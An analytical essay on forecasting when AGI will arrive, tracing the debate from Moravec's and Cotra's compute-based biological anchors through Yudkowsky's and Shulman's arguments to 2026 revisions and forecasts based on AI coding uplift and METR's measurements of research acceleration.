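
AGI becomes possible at the first time t when C(t) ≥ R(K(t)), where C is the computing power available, K is the state of knowledge and R is the computing power required given that knowledge. Moravec's method extrapolates C and sets R equal to the brain's computing power. But that is the power needed to run evolution's design, and researchers have to run their own. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 was about as powerful as a brain, but nobody knew what program would make it intelligent. Given what was known then, R might have been 10²⁰ or 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

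Yudkowsky illustrated the problem by joking that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain that this was true couldn't predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the minimum IQ today.

He was confident that R could eventually fall below the brain's figure. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so in a quick act of perception the brain can carry out only about 100 steps in sequence, and it makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A computer can do a billion steps in sequence, and some problems take far fewer operations in total when one step can use the result of the last. This is a good argument. He also pointed out that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, but that is weaker evidence because it concerns how much energy each operation uses, not how many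 operations thinking takes.

Cotra's model lets R fall as algorithms improve, but R's starting value is a problem. She estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. *Open Thread 422* quotes a comment by David Schneider-Joseph about the comparisons behind this figure, such as those of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most had little to do with AI algorithms and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet at the rate of progress in Cotra's model, algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years, so the answer should have depended heavily on the date.

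### The replies

Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had confused the claim that hardware matters most with the claim that only hardware matters, which is obviously false. Computing power for AI had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few powers of ten. Shulman read the experiments with old and new chess programs, among other evidence, as showing that hardware had contributed more, so he thought forecasters should model it most carefully. He also thought the dialogue made Moravec's argument look weaker than it was.

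Shulman drew several conclusions that don't require an exact value of R. Systems with less computing power than an insect's brain deserved low odds of becoming AGI. On Moravec's scale, a 1-MIPS computer is worth about 1,000 neurons, a hundredth of a housefly's, so the failures up to 1990 should not have been very surprising. The total computation performed by evolution makes extremely high requirements unlikely. If spending was about to move AI through much of the range between these extremes, the next decade or so deserved a large share of the probability of AGI's arrival.

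One reader asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing power would let alpha-beta pruning play Go as well as AlphaGo. Another answered that every algorithm works well only over a limited range of computing power, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. On this view, hardware seems to drive progress, but only if researchers reliably find a new algorithm when the old one stops improving. The record since 2012 supports this assumption much better than the record before 1990, when most AI researchers had no new range of computing power to explore.

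Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the method more modestly in 2021, arguing that it is useful for bounding the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. A reader can doubt every anchor and still think it unlikely that training needs more computation than all of evolution did. I find no fault with this as a bound on computation, but it is less secure as a bound on dates. Besides computation, evolution had a whole world in which animals were tested, and the price of computation might stop falling before anyone could afford 10⁴¹ FLOP.

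### What the forecast got wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what happened after 2020. It used Epoch AI data that John Crox had collected in 2025, when he was checking a related model by Tom Davidson. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from physical computation in the largest training runs and a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms.

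Cotra had expected algorithms to improve only about 1.3-fold a year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because she expected researchers to make less progress on a broad task than on a narrow test. Alexander explains that later work suggested a faster rate instead, because progress is slow on tasks where people have already found the easy improvements and faster on the hardest tasks of the day. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

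The same simplified calculation shows how much each error mattered:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Date of a trillionfold increase from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4-fold | 2052 |
| Cotra's, with the image study's rate unadjusted | 3.1-fold | 2044 |
| Cotra's, with the observed rate for algorithms | 5.5-fold | 2036 |
| All observed rates | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Algorithms were therefore the largest error, but physical computation also grew nearly twice as fast as she had assumed. Part of the reason is that companies trained their models for longer, which she had left out. (Alexander gives the expected yearly growth in effective compute as 3.6-fold, but this seems to be a slip, since it is his figure for the actual growth in physical computation.)

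Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. A tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by 2.6 years if growth is 2.4-fold a year, but by less than a year if growth is 10.7-fold.

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that one badly estimated input ruined the answer, but Crox's work on Davidson's model suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The model had predicted that AI could do essentially all the work in the economy by about 2040. Updating it for faster growth in effective compute moved the date to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Both changes together moved the date to late 2028, and averaging over a range of assumptions gave 2030. So about half of the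 revision came from a new estimate of R, the function Yudkowsky had said nobody knew.

Two early critics had noticed weaknesses that turned out to matter. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had entered single values instead of ranges for some inputs, which made the final forecast too confident.

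Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander finds that none had done so by early 2026, since larger training runs kept producing fairly predictable improvements. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would probably arrive before 2050, because either existing methods would succeed early or people would find better ones. Early success with existing methods now looks likely.

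### Forecasting without the brain

Newer models start from what AI systems can already do. The best known is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the model's first milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

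The model still uses effective compute, but it doesn't take the required amount from biology. In August 2026, AI Futures Project used three measures to estimate that amount: the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters preferred uplift. The simplest version of that method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

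Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, put the uplift in August at 2, guessed that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and expected the Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reached 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The inputs are uncertain, and an August uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029. The three measures gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

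The full model also includes a feedback loop. As AI does more of the research, algorithms improve faster, which produces better AI. Cotra's model had no such loop. Davidson added one in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

The first detailed outside evidence about the loop came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the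 public version of its report omits the evidence for this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed details that might help others go faster.

### Estimates in late 2026

Most current forecasts are for more specific milestones than AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would do better using AI alone than using the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

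Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of their change but thought some people were overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which predates METR's report on Anthropic, gave an earlier forecast for the full automation of AI research and development.

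| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |

These estimates can change quickly. Eli Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030 before METR's report and 2027 within days after it. A three-year revision after one report suggests that the earlier estimate was based on rather little evidence, and the new one depends heavily on an acceleration that METR could measure only roughly.

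The main objection is that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on task length, but less so for those based on uplift, which already depends on how useful AI is in real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

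### What still depends on the methods

The forecasts in the table depend on whether methods like today's can keep improving until they reach the milestone, and not much on the brain's computing power. The AI Futures Model treats better algorithms as steady growth in effective compute, so it does not separately account for the possibility that a necessary idea is missing. If one is, coding uplift might level off at 5 or 10, and the calculation that gives May 2028 would give no date.

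The forecasters allow for this by adjusting the model's output. In August, Brendan Halstead's version gave the Automated Coder a nearly 90% chance of arriving by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 80%, partly because the model might leave out some problems.

The Automated Coder depends least on undiscovered methods, because AI already does much of the work and a computer can check many of the results. The Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, the ability to choose which ideas and experiments to pursue. Preliminary tests cited by Halstead suggest that one recent model matches human experts at this, but only on problems with checkable answers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI depends most on undiscovered methods, because it must also do well at work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

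According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. A forecast of 2027 therefore depends on either people supplying any important missing ideas by then or AI systems soon becoming able to find them.
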